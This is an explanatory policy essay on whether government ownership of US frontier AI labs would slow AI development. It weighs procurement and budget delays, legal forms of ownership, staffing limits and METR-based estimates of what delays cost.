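# Would state ownership slow AI development through bureaucratic caution?

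## The argument and the worry it answers

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, raise money from investors, compete for customers and largely decide what to train next. Under state ownership, a government would control such a developer as its controlling shareholder, through a state company or by running it as an agency. In June 2026 President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both spoke in favour of public stakes in the leading AI companies. Their support made the old question of whether government ownership speeds up or slows down an organisation a practical one for AI.

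Many people fear that state ownership would make AI development faster and more reckless. They worry about racing, in which a government that owns a developer treats it as a national champion and drives it forward in a contest with other states. The worry is partly about money and partly about power. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warned in The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* that a government with shares would focus less on protecting the public than on making its investment pay. In their June 2026 essay *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) expected such a government to clear away regulations and promote AI even for tasks it suits badly. As an example, they argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies, in which its state fund has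 large holdings, has held back its climate policy. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), thinks the biggest risk is that a government with the strongest AI systems and nothing to restrain it becomes "the bad guy itself".

### Five premises

The opposite argument starts from how public bodies work, whatever their leaders want from AI. They answer to legislators and buy goods and services through procurement, a regulated process with set steps. Their officials practise blame avoidance, choosing the action that draws the least blame even when another has a better expected result. Together these produce bureaucratic caution: delay or refusal that comes from rules, reviews and fear of blame, whether or not it reduces any danger. On this view, a state-owned developer would move more slowly than a privately funded lab, the opposite of the effect feared in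 the racing worry.

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises.

1. Public ownership brings rules and political oversight.
2. The rules and the oversight lengthen decisions.
3. The delay falls on steps that set the pace of AI development.
4. Governments do not waive the rules when the stakes rise.
5. Other developers do not fill the gap.

All five steps have to be true for the argument to work. As an illustration, if each had an independent four-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

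The premise about pace depends on where the delays fall. A project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, so a delay elsewhere doesn't affect the finish date until it uses up the slack. Suppose a new model needs a data centre that takes eighteen months to build and a licence for training data that takes four months to get. A legal review that doubles the wait for the licence doesn't delay the model, because the data centre still isn't ready. A planning review that adds eight months to the data centre makes the model eight months late. An owner can therefore be very bureaucratic and barely slow its developer, or slow it badly through a single committee.

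The argument depends on the premise that a government would not waive its own procedures. The racing worry challenges that premise, because a government has the most reason to suspend its procedures when it believes it is in a race. The two views therefore disagree about whether the procedures would stay in force during a race, and past state programs offer some evidence on which is right.

Without the premise about other developers, the argument shows only that one organisation slows down. The frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, whoever built them, could keep advancing without that organisation. How long the frontier would be delayed depends on how much time separates the slowed developer from the next one behind it, and on how many developers the government owns. The research group Forethought has analysed this for the case of a single Western project.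 A slower frontier would not necessarily be safer, and showing that it would be takes a further argument about what people would do with the extra time.

### What a government might own

In much of the public debate, "nationalisation" means anything from a government stake of a few percent to a federal agency. These forms differ in who makes decisions, and therefore in how much bureaucracy they would bring.

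| Form | What the government holds | US example or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Equity stake | Shares in a company that others control | 9.9 percent of Intel; the reported 5 percent of OpenAI |
| Golden share | Special rights over certain decisions, whatever the size of the holding | US Steel |
| Controlling shareholding or state company | Enough votes to direct the company | Senator Sanders's bill comes close, at exactly half |
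| Contractor-operated laboratory | The facility, which a university or company runs under contract | Most nuclear weapons laboratories |
| Government agency | The whole organisation, including its payroll | Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan for OpenAI and Anthropic |

An equity stake alone falls short of state ownership, since others still direct the company. It also does little to support the premise that ownership brings rules, because federal purchasing and hiring regulations bind agencies and don't apply to a company just because the government holds some of its shares. A small stake can bring political pressure, however. Adam Thierer, writing in 2026 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In that case a government shareholder did overrule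 managers, but it did so to keep a plant open, which does not resemble a cautious review of a risky product.

Three proposals were circulating by the summer of 2026, and Trump's was the vaguest. He told reporters on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public", but the size of the stakes was unclear, according to Maria Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). Nick Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as candidates. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate its shares rather than sell them, and that Anthropic was not in talks about giving any. People close to the discussions said in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* that the legal mechanism was unclear and the deal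 might never come together. Trump had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News found in June 2026 that the fund did not yet exist.

OpenAI's own idea became public at the start of July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that every leading US lab give 5 percent of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* put OpenAI's share at about $42.6 billion, based on a valuation of $852 billion. The talks were very preliminary, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. A week later, Altman said reports of the offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies", according to Lorelei Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks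 with U.S* (2026).

Senator Sanders's plan goes much further. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced on 18 June as S. 4825, would give the government half of every large AI company through a one-time tax payable in newly issued shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. The bill's details still matter because it is the most fully specified model of public control over AI companies in the American debate.

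The tax in the U.S. Senate bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. The president would appoint a seven-member commission from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the shares, publish its votes every quarter, and place as many directors on each board as the shares allow. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any motion that needs a majority but could not pass one alone, which favours leaving things as they are. The companies would keep their own purchasing departments and pay scales, so any slowness would have to come from the boardroom.

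### Slow at what, and for what reason

"AI development" covers at least three activities, and a government owner could slow one without slowing the others. Research speed is how fast a developer finds better methods and trains better models. Building speed is how fast it adds computing capacity, which takes chips, electricity and data centres. Release speed is how fast a finished model reaches public use.

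The US government already delays private labs' model releases without owning any part of the labs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners under pressure from the Trump administration, then opened them to the public on 9 July after officials gave approval. Anthropic had to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time after the Commerce Department barred foreign access to them. Those restrictions ended in late June, once the company had added cybersecurity safeguards. Smillie reports both episodes and Altman's guess that the next review would go "much smoother". A state developer should therefore be compared with a private lab under this kind of pressure, and ownership may add less delay than it first appears. It could even reduce delay, since a government with a stake in OpenAI would, as Axios observed, have a financial interest in its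 own decision on whether to hold a model back.

A release delay also slows AI less than one might think from the headlines, because the developer can use the finished model in its own research in the meantime. The laboratory keeps working, though the delay in revenue may eventually slow the building of data centres.

The most concrete predictions about building data centres come from Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He expects legislators to fight over which district gets a public data centre, or to keep it out of their own, and future administrations to insist on union staff or American-made equipment. He cites the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor plants, as a case where Congress attached many such conditions. He thinks a public data centre would therefore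 cost more than a private one and take far longer to finish. He gives no figures for the delay, but the mechanism he describes is specific and affects construction, which probably does set the pace of AI development.

The claims about research are more general. Thierer predicts that nationalisation would bring extensive review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates, and that bottom-up discovery would suffer because bureaucracies are good at preserving what exists. This may well be right for a government agency, but it is much less obvious for a company in which the Treasury holds 5% of the shares. Thierer distinguishes "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) from "soft" (equity stakes and profit-sharing) but treats them alike, saying that both rest on the same mistaken premise.

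Slowness also has two different causes. An organisation can be slow from caution, when it could act but rules, reviews or fear of blame hold it back, or from incapacity, when it lacks the people, money or equipment to go faster. Much of what critics cite as evidence of bureaucratic drag is really evidence of incapacity. Nighohossian points to the federal tax agency, which needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a programming language that private firms have almost abandoned, and to Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website that failed at its launch in 2013 after years of preparation. Healthcare.gov is weak evidence that public bodies are cautious, because a cautious agency would have postponed the launch.

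The usual explanation for state incapacity is staffing. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, called the workforce the biggest hurdle for any public AI program and dismissed the belief that a government could hire and keep leading experts just by paying more. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard's concerns about what happens to a lab under state pressure include the know-how that its staff carry in their heads. Senator Sanders's bill would also make it harder to pay staff in stock. Whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government, so the other owners would be diluted twice as fast.

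Slowness caused by caution has different consequences from slowness caused by incapacity. More money and better salaries can fix some incapacity, but they don't make an organisation less cautious. A cautious organisation may catch a dangerous flaw in review, whereas one that has lost its best engineers has probably lost safety researchers too. People who leave over pay go to competitors, which then speed up. Incapacity can therefore give rivals staff as well as the time they would gain from a developer's caution. This makes slowness from incapacity worse for anyone who hopes state ownership would slow AI as a whole.

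### Who argues what

The most forceful arguments that state ownership would cause delay come from its opponents, who consider the delay a drawback. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, predicts that a federal seat in the boardroom would bring progress to a "screeching halt" because Washington moves slowly. The prediction is about equity stakes, and for those it looks exaggerated. The government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel in August 2025, and Axios reported that the shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026. Share prices are a poor measure of engineering speed, and chip stocks in general rose over that period, but investors evidently did not expect progress to stop.

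In "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", a column for The Free Press on 15 March 2026, Cowen argues mostly from organisational capacity. As TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises the column, he grants that top-down control built the atomic bomb but holds that private firms built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a far larger role in the economy. He notes that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and argues that governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software and that a move to bureaucratic procurement would ruin the companies that drive progress. Only the procurement point is about bureaucracy rather than incapacity. Cowen still sees a role for the state. He asks for "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement" alongside private development, and for some anti-war scepticism about what the government would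 do with the results.

In June, Schneier and Nathan Sanders objected to Senator Sanders's half-share because it would tie the public interest to company valuations. They preferred a "public option", a model that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed full public ownership if the two companies fail in the financial markets. Research and product work would go to public bodies resembling the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. The public owner would limit training according to its cost and its benefit to the public, instead of continuing rival training runs at ever larger scale. It would aim at useful tools rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do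 most of what people can.

The two essays are more compatible than they seem. An agency has no share price to defend, so the commercial half of the racing worry mostly disappears when a government goes from owning some of a company to owning all of it. Government rules on purchasing and hiring also begin to apply at that point. A government with a small stake therefore has an investor's reason to hurry and few of the procedures that would slow it down, while an agency has those procedures and little commercial reason to hurry. But the fear of a military contest could apply to an agency just as easily.

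Schneier and Nathan Sanders credit institutions like their proposed public labs with world-shaping work in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, and they do not present the labs as slow. Yet two of their terms would slow a developer. The limit on training would do so deliberately. Pay in line with the civil service would do so by leaving the labs less able to do the work, and they accept that dissatisfied employees may "go elsewhere". The plan is also unclear about the labs' legal form. They call for government agencies and compare them to national laboratories, but contractors run most of the energy department's laboratories, with staff outside the civil service.

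Some writers on AI safety welcome delay because it would give researchers longer to learn how to control powerful systems. AI Impacts' 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* complained that people in the field showed little interest in the idea. It also discussed the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that a slowdown brought about by safety advocates would fall mainly on the United States, while developers elsewhere would go fast. Cowen, Thierer and NetChoice make much the same point about rival countries, though they accept that public ownership slows a developer. Someone who looks to bureaucracy for safety therefore has to agree with these critics that public ownership causes delay, but reject their claim that competitors would not wait.

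Senator Sanders wants the delay to be deliberate. The public "must have the ability to slow it down", he said in a release from his Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Bureaucratic caution, by contrast, slows an organisation whether or not anyone intends it. A different commission could also use the same votes to press for speed. The bill itself makes Sanders's aim harder to achieve, because it forbids the commission to use its votes in competing AI companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. The commission could try to hold back each company separately, but a joint slowdown, in which no company loses ground to another, might well be illegal.

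## How rules on spending, buying and hiring would slow a state developer

A private lab that needs more chips signs a contract with a supplier, but a US agency has to get money from Congress, run a competition, answer any losing bidder who objects, and persuade a security official that the finished system is safe to switch on. Public records show how long most of these steps take, so the claim that public rules lengthen decisions is one of the easier parts of the argument to check.

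### One order of chips

Suppose an agency decides in April 2027 that it needs $2 billion of AI chips. The federal financial year starts in October, and agencies send their requests to the White House budget office about a year earlier. The agency's next regular chance to ask is therefore in September 2027, for the year beginning in October 2028. The president sends a combined budget to Congress early in 2028, and Congress is supposed to pass it by 1 October. If everyone keeps to this calendar, the agency waits eighteen months for the money.

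Congress usually fails to pass a full budget by 1 October, when the government's financial year starts. When funding lapsed on that date in 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and rules on contract disputes, had to stop its dispute work for 43 days. Another lapse closed parts of the government from 14 February to 30 April 2026, so some agencies had no settled budget seven months into the financial year. When Congress extends the old budget for a few months, it normally forbids agencies to start new projects with the money, and a first large order of chips would probably count as a new project.

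The Antideficiency Act forbids agency officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, and an official who knowingly breaks it can face criminal penalties. Private labs take a riskier but much faster approach. They have signed computing contracts worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, jhallard notes, on the assumption that later fundraising would cover the bill.

Once the money arrives, the agency invites offers and compares them. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time from that invitation, called a solicitation, to the award. For Pentagon contracts and orders worth $50 million or more, the median rose from 185 days in fiscal year 2019 to 255 days in 2022. For those worth between $250,000 and $50 million, it fell from 36 days to 29. These figures leave out the time spent preparing the request. A planning guide from one contracting office, Marine Corps Installations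 West's *Procurement Administrative Lead Time*, starts the count when the office accepts a complete request and allows 365 days for any purchase above $50 million.

For comparison, xAI says it built a Memphis data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days in 2024. It had presumably lined up the chips before the 122 days began, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Still, the median large Pentagon contract takes twice as long to award, before anything is delivered.

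A losing bidder can then file a bid protest, a formal complaint that the agency broke the rules of the competition. A timely protest to GAO normally freezes the contract until GAO decides, which it must do by law within 100 days. GAO met that limit in every case in fiscal year 2025 (GAO, 2025), and did so again in 2026 apart from the extra days it added because of the shutdown. Companies filed 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). GAO upheld only 53 of the 380 it decided on their merits, but 52 percent of protesters got some relief, largely because agencies agreed to correct something before GAO ruled. A company that loses a $2 billion order therefore has good reason to protest.

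Protesters can also go to court, and SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes that GAO's numbers exclude the many cases filed at the Court of Federal Claims, which has no 100-day limit. The Pentagon invited offers for a single large cloud-computing contract, known as JEDI, in July 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after it first invited offers. JEDI is an extreme case, but an order for a state developer would also be a very large purchase of computing that rival technology companies badly wanted.

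The last step is security authorisation. Before a federal computer system starts work, assessors must check it against a long list of controls, and a named official must then sign a statement accepting the risk of running it. The government publishes no median time for this step, but it commonly takes from a few months to more than a year. Assessors can do part of the work while technicians install the machines.

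| Step | Typical duration | Earliest end in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request and appropriation | About 18 months | October 2028 |
| Solicitation to award | 255 days | June 2029 |
| Protest at GAO, if a bidder files one | Up to 100 days | Late September 2029 |
| Delivery, installation and security authorisation | No official median | Probably 2030 |

The agency would wait almost two and a half years before the supplier could start, or about three if Congress were as late as it was in 2026. Nvidia, the main supplier, has aimed to release a new generation of AI chips roughly every year, so the chips the agency had in mind when it wrote its request would be two generations old by the time of the award. A careful buyer would specify performance rather than a model number. Government laboratories buy their supercomputers through a version of this process.

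People who expect public AI to be slow often cite weapons programs, where the delays are far longer. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon's major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and the average will probably rise because several programs have not yet reported how late they are. This figure is a poor guide to how long a state developer would need to train a model, because a new submarine needs shipyards and technology that doesn't exist when the program starts, while AI chips are finished commercial products. GAO blames part of the delay on overly prescriptive requirements, which could easily delay an AI program too, but much of what it describes is engineering that turned out to be harder than planned.

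Officials can also shorten nearly every step in the example. Congress can pass emergency spending within weeks, as it did in March 2020 at the start of the pandemic. An agency can move money from another program if Congress agrees, or issue the solicitation before the budget passes and make the award conditional on funds. It can skip the competition when the need is urgent enough, and override the freeze that follows a protest. The government also has powers that a private lab lacks. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require suppliers to fill its orders first, and jhallard suggests that officials could press grid operators in the same way. The purchase would take two and a half years if the agency's leaders treated it as ordinary, but they could lawfully go much faster if they believed they were in a race.

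### Which owners the rules bind

The agency in the example must follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchases. The FAR covers executive agencies that spend money appropriated by Congress. It counts wholly government-owned corporations as agencies, but Congress can set different rules in a corporation's founding law, and often has. The Postal Service, for example, is exempt from most federal procurement law.

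The federal government can control a company without applying its usual purchasing rules to it, as it does with Amtrak, the national passenger railway. The government holds all of Amtrak's preferred stock, the president nominates most of its board, and the company depends on federal grants. But by law Amtrak is not a government department or agency, and it buys trains under its own procedures, subject to some grant conditions. A state developer set up this way would avoid the solicitation rules and GAO protests described above, but it would still have to wait for Congress whenever it needed public money.

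Contractor-operated laboratories avoid some of these delays but not others. Their money comes from the yearly budget, so every late appropriation affects them. But the contractor does the buying through a purchasing system that the energy department has approved, and the FAR doesn't apply directly to those purchases. The department reviews the largest ones, and GAO generally refuses to hear protests about the contractor's purchases.

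| Form of ownership | Buying rules | Pay and hiring | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The FAR in full | Civil service, unless Congress exempts it | Yearly budget |
| Wholly owned government corporation | The FAR, unless its founding law differs | Depends on its founding law | Often its own revenue |
| State-controlled company (Amtrak) | Its own, plus conditions on grants | Its own | Revenue and yearly grants |
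| Contractor-operated laboratory | The contractor's, with federal approval | The contractor's, with a limit on what the government refunds | Yearly budget |
| Equity stake | Its own | Its own | Investors and revenue |

So procedural delay depends mostly on the developer's legal form, and only loosely on how much of it the government owns. A government could own every share in a developer and leave it nearly as free to buy chips as OpenAI is, or it could create a small agency and subject it to every government rule on spending, buying and hiring.

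European Union law uses a different test. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, an organisation must follow the public rules if it has its own legal personality and was set up to meet a general need "not having an industrial or commercial character", and if the state mostly finances it, supervises its management or appoints more than half its board. A state-owned developer that sold its models in a competitive market and bore its own losses would have the strongest commercial reason to hurry, and it would probably be exempt from these rules. A developer that lived on grants and gave its models to schools and hospitals would probably have to follow them.

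Where the European rules apply, the mandatory minimum periods are short. Bidders get about 35 days to submit an offer in an open competition, and the buyer then waits at least ten days between announcing a winner and signing, so that losers can object. Actual procedures take longer, and the European Court of Auditors reported in 2023 that the average had grown from about 63 days in 2011 to about 96 in 2021. Procurement has therefore slowed in Europe as well as in the United States. But most of those purchases were far smaller than $50 million, so the figures don't show that Europe would buy AI chips faster than the Pentagon.

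### What a delay costs

How much a delay of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. The evaluation group METR tracks this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

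If the leader's time horizon doubles every *D* months, a developer that is *L* months behind has a time horizon that is 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the leader's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer six months behind would have about 31 percent of the leader's time horizon. The best public models in METR's November report had time horizons of about 27 hours, so the late developer's model would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. The result is fairly sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 131 days for models since 2023, which would raise the late developer's share to 38 percent. METR's estimate for the whole period it had measured was about 196 days, which would raise the share to just over half.

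A delay that recurs in every development cycle is worse. Suppose a developer needs four months to train a model, test it and learn enough to start on the next one. In two years it completes six cycles. If approvals add two months to each cycle, it completes four. It then works at two-thirds of the leader's speed and falls another month behind every three months. The next table gives its time horizon as a share of the leader's, using the 3.6-month doubling time and assuming progress depends only on the number of cycles completed.

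| Time since the start | One delay of 2 months | One delay of 6 months | 2 months added to every 4-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 68% | 31% | 46% |
| 2 years | 68% | 31% | 21% |
| 3 years | 68% | 31% | 10% |

A single delay leaves the state developer behind by a constant proportion, because both developers then improve at the same rate. The repeated delay sets it back less than a six-month late start for the first year and a half, and more after that. A government that wanted its developer to keep up would therefore do better to accept one long, painful founding process than a modest review before every training run.

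Buying chips would delay a state developer only occasionally, since a developer places a large order every year or two and trains many models on the same machines. An agency can also sign one large framework contract and place smaller orders under it, which may partly explain why the median for purchases below $50 million was only 29 days. The approvals that would recur in every cycle are those for starting a training run, using a new dataset or hiring an outside firm for testing. No statute requires an AI developer to ask an oversight board before each run. Whether a state developer would have to depends much more on what its overseers want than on the FAR.

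The table probably exaggerates the gap. A manager who knows that approval takes two months can request it while the previous model is still training, so the review adds no delay. A developer that has fallen behind can also copy published or leaked methods, so it is unlikely to drop to a tenth of the leader's level and keep falling. But the basic result holds if some of the review can't overlap with other work.

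### Staff who leave, and staff who can't join

Pay is the best-known obstacle to hiring AI researchers into government. The main federal pay scale was capped at a little under $200,000 in 2026. Congress allows more for certain critical posts, but still far less than top researchers earn in private labs. This gap matters because a few people do so much of the important work. Jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, guesses that a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th.

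But money isn't enough. Jhallard also points to Meta, which hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up with the top US labs in early 2026. Many of the best researchers are already rich and choose an employer for its mission and the people they would work with, so a public lab could benefit if they believed in its purpose. Lockwood, who has worked in both government and industry, is less hopeful. He thinks people will keep leaving government for industry until government offers competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, all at once.

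The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, reported that filling a post took an average of about 101 days in fiscal year 2023, and the government set a target of under 80 days in 2025. A top-secret clearance took roughly another eight months in 2025. Someone who had to wait for the offer and then the clearance would start nearly a year after applying. In that time, METR's time horizons would double three times. Temporary clearances shorten the wait for some people. But clearances are generally for citizens only, and jhallard notes that a meaningful share of frontier lab staff are in the country on visas.

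Staff shortages also cause some procurement delay, because there are too few officials to carry out the procedures. Most of the weapons programs that GAO surveyed in 2026 reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most had not replaced the staff who left.

Jhallard is mainly interested in what would happen if the government took control of a lab against the lab's will. The scenario starts from a real dispute in February 2026, when the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service, and then designated the company a supply chain risk. In jhallard's fictional sequel, the department obtains Anthropic's latest model, finds that it refuses certain military and surveillance tasks, and forces the company to train a version without the refusals.

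In the scenario, employees don't strike, but they stop working late, write more formally to each other, and document decisions to protect themselves where they would once have gone ahead. The modified model takes twice as long as usual to arrive. Then three or four important people leave within a month, probably beginning with senior researchers in alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Reorganising their teams takes up the time of everyone around them. Investors notice, raising money gets harder, and the government has to guarantee the company's computing contracts. In exchange, it demands board seats, reports and classified work, which divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. By the end, the government controls the lab, but the lab is no longer among the leading AI developers.

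This scenario proves little as a forecast, and jhallard calls it a thought experiment with invented specifics. But it shows that bureaucratic caution can begin among a private company's staff before any federal rule applies to them. The scenario depends heavily on coercion, and staff who resent a forced contract might not resent a shareholder who provides money and makes few demands.

Contractor-operated laboratories can avoid the government pay scale because the contractor sets its scientists' salaries. Federal law limits how much of each salary the government will reimburse, but in the mid-2020s the limit was above $600,000, and exceptions were possible for scientists and engineers. Lockwood cites Oak Ridge National Laboratory, run by the contractor UT-Battelle, as evidence that the arrangement works, and warns that absorbing such laboratories into the government would add compliance costs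 and make them less agile. A salary of $600,000 would be competitive for a good engineer, but it would not be enough to outbid Meta for the few people it was trying to hire. Higher salaries also would not solve the problem of clearances.

The AI commentator Andrew Curran replies, more radically, that automated research would remove the need for staff, and so the problem of hiring and keeping them. Jhallard concedes much of this, arguing that a lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers would break down under government pressure, but one that relies on 15 executives and a largely automated research process looks more like a defence contractor, which governments have decades of experience in managing. On this view, a government could wait until the people who might walk out were no longer needed. Jhallard doesn't know whether the last fifty or so researchers can be automated, and thinks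 nobody inside the labs knows either.

If Curran is right, the staffing problem goes away, but each remaining approval holds the developer back more. Automated research would presumably shorten the development cycle, but it wouldn't by itself shorten a two-month review. A developer with one-month cycles completes 24 in two years. Adding two months of approvals to each cycle cuts that to eight, a loss of two-thirds, while a developer with four-month cycles would lose only one-third. Automated researchers also run on chips, so more of the lab's progress would depend on the purchases that federal rules slow down most. Unless the government also automated its reviews, a public lab without staffing problems could fall behind faster than one with them.

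### Giving officials more freedom

The best experimental evidence suggests that a government may not always have to accept more waste and corruption to buy things faster. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best, Khan and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, and 600 officials who bought everyday goods such as paper and printer ink for public offices. Normally, government auditors had to approve each purchase before anyone paid for it, and they could keep asking for more documents. The researchers randomly gave some officials more autonomy, including a fixed list of the documents that auditors could demand and more cash to spend without prior approval. They offered a second group bonuses for good performance, gave a third group both, and changed nothing for the rest.

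Officials with more autonomy paid 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. The savings were larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, which suggests that the approvals had been raising prices, perhaps because suppliers charge more when they expect to be paid late. Bonuses did little except where the auditor was prompt, since an official who can't get a purchase approved can't earn the bonus.

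This supports the premise that oversight slows decisions, and it shows that some of the delay protects nobody. But the experiment measured prices rather than speed, and it covered simple goods, such as printer ink, whose quality is easy to check. Those purchases are very different from a $2 billion computing contract, where one bad decision can waste more money than all the purchases in the study. The finding about who holds the power to delay does carry over. If one slow approver accounts for most of the wait, a government can speed up its developer by changing that approver's powers, without changing its other rules.

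In the United States, Congress already lets the Pentagon and some other agencies sign flexible contracts known as "other transactions", which fall outside the FAR and most procurement statutes. The agency negotiates terms much as a company would, and GAO will hear only a narrow kind of protest. The Pentagon used one in June 2025 for an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, so such contracts are already being used for frontier AI. It is harder to establish whether they are faster on average. GAO concluded in 2025 that the Pentagon needed better contract data before it could judge how effective these agreements were.

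The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) since 2025. It first gave agencies simplified text that they could temporarily use in place of the official rules. *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that many agencies have issued solicitations and contracts on the new terms, and that formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026. By 18 September the government had proposed eight of the twelve sets of rules it plans, with no date for the final versions, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The proposals would cut the requirements for buying commercial products, such as AI chips, and change how officials may talk to bidders during a competition. They would also make it more attractive to take a protest to the agency itself. Protesters there could get redacted copies of the agency's technical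 evaluation, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*.

Few effects have been measured so far. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) announced that one change was "already saving months of time". That change concerns audits of the settlements the government negotiates after ending a contract early, so it wouldn't get chips delivered any sooner. Another proposal replaces a five-page regulation on written purchasing plans with a one-page tip sheet and lets officials present some plans orally. That may well save time before a solicitation, but OMB gives no figure. The GAO medians for award times end in 2022, too early to show whether the rewrite has worked.

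Earlier attempts to speed up government buying give some reason to doubt that lighter procedures would be enough. The Pentagon has a fast route for weapons, the "middle tier of acquisition", which is meant to produce a prototype or a usable system within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, and that programs it reviewed were finishing without anything the military could field. The lighter procedures removed some of the waiting but did not make the engineering easier. An AI developer buying proven chips would have less of this problem than one trying to design its own.

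The rewrite is also limited to rules that officials wrote. The yearly budget, the duty to hold competitions and the right to protest all come from acts of Congress. To remove most of the two and a half years in the chip example, Congress would have to exempt the developer, as it exempted the Postal Service in peacetime and military contracts, including those for the atomic bomb project, during the Second World War.

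## Whether people in public organisations take fewer risks

A state developer that Congress exempted from most of these rules could still be slow if its staff avoided risks that a private lab would take. The popular belief that public employees are cautious combines three claims: cautious people choose public jobs, public jobs make people cautious, and public organisations act cautiously whoever works in them. How quickly a private lab would change after a government took it over depends on which claims are true. If caution depends on who applies for the jobs, the lab would change only as researchers left and others replaced them. If the work makes people cautious, the change would probably take years. If caution comes from an organisation's rules and rewards, the same researchers could start behaving differently within months.

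### Who chooses public jobs

Most studies find that cautious people are slightly more likely to work for the state. In *Public Sector Employees* (2012), Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues tested this with real rewards instead of asking people how bold they were. At the end of a Dutch work survey in 2000, respondents could choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity, each worth 25 guilders (about €11). Of the 2,662 employees analysed, 48 percent of those in the private sector chose the lottery ticket, compared with 35 percent in the public sector.

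About half of that gap came from other differences between the groups. For example, women made up 42 percent of the public employees but 18 percent of the private ones, and women were less likely than men to choose the ticket. After allowing for sex, age, education, income and family, Buurman and colleagues put the gap at 6.6 percentage points, a little over half the gap between men and women.

Choosing a lottery ticket is also an imperfect measure of caution. Employees with more education chose the ticket less often, although earlier studies had found educated people more willing to take risks, so the choice probably reflects attitudes to gambling as well. But private employees already face a greater risk of losing their jobs, which might make them less keen on an extra gamble. If so, the real difference in temperament between public and private employees is larger than the difference in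 their lottery choices.

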